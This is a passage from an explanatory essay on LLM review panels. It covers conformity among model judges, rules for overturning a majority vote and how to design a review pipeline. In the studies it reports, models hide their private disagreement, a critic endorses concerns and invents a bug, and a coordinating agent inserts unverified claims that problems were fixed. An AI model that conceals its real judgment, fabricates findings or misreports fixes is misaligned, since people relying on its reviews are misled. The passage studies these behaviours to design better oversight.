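- *γ* is the net rate at which models that state their own view, and see others dissent, move towards the right answer.

When nearly everyone is wrong, the few who are right gain followers if (1 − *c*)*γ* is greater than *ca*. The left side measures correction through open dissent, and the right side measures loss through conformity. This means *c* must be below *γ* / (*γ* + *a*). With *γ* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, a correct minority can win only if models hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

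To estimate the rates, the researchers compared each model's public statements with its answers to a separate query that the other models couldn't see. In the task, each model held different clues, and the group had to share them to find the answer. Across nine models, discussion helped less the further *c* rose above its threshold. Telling the models to answer honestly reduced hidden dissent, and telling them to value cohesion increased it.

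Models that reason at length before answering hid disagreement less often, but they also privately adopted the majority's answer more often, and discussion helped them more when their reasoning was switched off. Asking reviewers to speak up is therefore not always enough. The formula also assumes that each model sees at least three others, so its threshold can't be applied directly to a panel of three, where each reviewer sees only two.

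If only one reviewer has read the relevant table, that reviewer is in a similar position to a model with a private clue. People handle this situation badly. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human groups spent much more time on information they all had than on information only one member had.

The evidence is less clear on how much support a dissenter needs. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, found that when one dissenter gave a correct argument, the rate at which models abandoned right answers fell by 54 to 73 percentage points. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), one ally among seven peers lowered the conformity of larger models only from 7.1% to 6.0%. Smaller models conformed slightly more with one ally than with none, and stopped conforming only once the wrong answer was nearly outnumbered.

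Both studies tested whether support keeps a model from giving up an answer. Reviewer A has to keep its criticism, but it also has to convince B or C, who missed the flaw.

### Overruling the majority

A pipeline could instead keep the majority vote unless the minority seems to be right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,754 questions with a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. After two rounds of debate, the panel was split 2–1 on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of them.

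| Rule for overturning a majority | Rightly overturned | Wrongly overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 |
| Trained program, only when fairly sure | 39 | 9 |

GPT-4o had some ability to recognise a correct minority. When it overturned the vote, it was right 43% of the time, compared with about 26% for overturning at random. But it had to be right more than half the time to improve on the vote, so it made the results worse.

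The trained program uses 22 features of the debate, such as how many endorsements each side received, whether the minority kept its position, and whether it offered anything new. GPT-4o supplies eight of these by rating the arguments. Even without those eight, the program overturned 32 majorities rightly and 7 wrongly. It was best at school mathematics, where all 11 of its interventions were right, probably because a calculation mistake is easy to point out. On common-sense questions, 3 of 5 were right.

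Because it is cautious, it recovered only 22% of the correct minorities. The reported gain is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each set of questions using the same predictions they reported results on. One threshold for all six sets would have reduced the net gain from 1.71 to 1.08 percentage points.

He and colleagues count the harm of a wrong intervention as equal to the benefit of a right one. That is reasonable for answers, but for a list of issues the best weighting can depend on how the list is used. A person who checks every item might accept 94 false complaints to recover 70 real flaws. For a model that edits the text automatically, the cautious rule would be better, provided someone first trains it on contested issues that people have labelled.

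### Why contested issues are different

In all these verdict experiments, every judge took a position. But when only Reviewer A questions the figure 340, B and C may have no position. If they see that one reviewer in three raised the issue, they may count their own silence as two votes against it. If they see only the claim, they could instead be biased toward accepting it, since a bare assertion was enough to sway the models in Hu and Qu's experiment.

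The debate would be pointless if reviewers always conformed in the same direction, because a pipeline can produce the same final list of issues without a debate. If reviewers dropped every issue that others hadn't raised, only the issues they already agreed on would remain. If they accepted every issue that another reviewer had raised, the list would include all the issues.

RoundtableReview reduces the first risk by making every reviewer take a position on every comment. In SummQ, reviewers apparently never read one another's arguments, so they can't pick up errors from them. Adding those arguments to the prompt would make SummQ more of a debate, but errors could then spread between reviewers.

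In two studies, the reviewers' output is closer to a list of issues. *Adversarial Review* (2026) tested code review by a reviewer and a critic who reply to each other. The first version had an F1 score of 0.457, while three other methods scored around 0.50. In one case, the critic endorsed all of the reviewer's tentative concerns and added a speculative bug of its own, and a judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In another, the reviewer dismissed the critic's objection without citing any code, and a real bug disappeared from the review. Revising the instructions while keeping the exchange raised F1 to 0.533, the highest score in the comparison.

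*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents that had worked together on a task which parts of their system had caused a failure. Each agent could name several parts, so its vote resembled a short list of issues. When the agents examined the record separately and then voted in private, they beat a single evaluator in all nine combinations of model and test, by up to 50 percentage points.

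When the agents read one another's reports before voting, they tended to settle on the same part, often the wrong one. Questioning one another didn't correct this. The summary they received ended with the parts that more than one agent had flagged, much like a list of agreed issues. Even with the sharing and questioning, the agents beat the single evaluator in eight of the nine combinations, so the exchange lost only some of the benefit of separate assessment. But each of these agents had done a different part of the task, and reviewers who all read the same report have less private knowledge to lose.

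### Keeping the first opinions

A pipeline should save each critique before its reviewer sees another reviewer's. Reviewers can easily lose their independence by accident. In the coding system described in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), a coordinating agent added its own text to 39 of 81 review requests, including summaries of earlier findings and claims that the problems had been fixed.

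The reviewers can then vote separately on each contested issue, choosing between "real", "false" and "could not determine". The third option is there so that silence is not counted as a denial. The request should state the issue once and leave out who raised it and how many agreed. This vote is a second look at the issue and may remove some disagreement, so it can't replace the original critiques in the record.

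The evidence check should come next, before any debate. For the figure 340, that means retrieving the table and the sentence it supports. For a bug, it means running a test, as Agarwal came to require. If the table settles the issue, the reviewers should not vote on it, because the correct answer could still lose. Debate should be kept for issues that remain open, though for some of those, a fresh model that reads the separate opinions may be enough. This also avoids the exchange between reviewers, which MultiCritique deliberately omits.

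If there is a debate, the pipeline should compare each reviewer's later vote with its first. If Reviewer A withdraws its claim because B has found a passage showing that 340 is correct, the adjudicator can check that passage. But if A withdraws because the others disagree, the original claim should stay open.

The final list should show the votes from before and after discussion. An entry marked "raised by one reviewer, supported by three after discussion" means that one reviewer found the issue independently and the other two supported it later. Readers can also use this record to find issues that a reviewer raised and the panel then unanimously discarded. A person with time for only a few checks could start with those.
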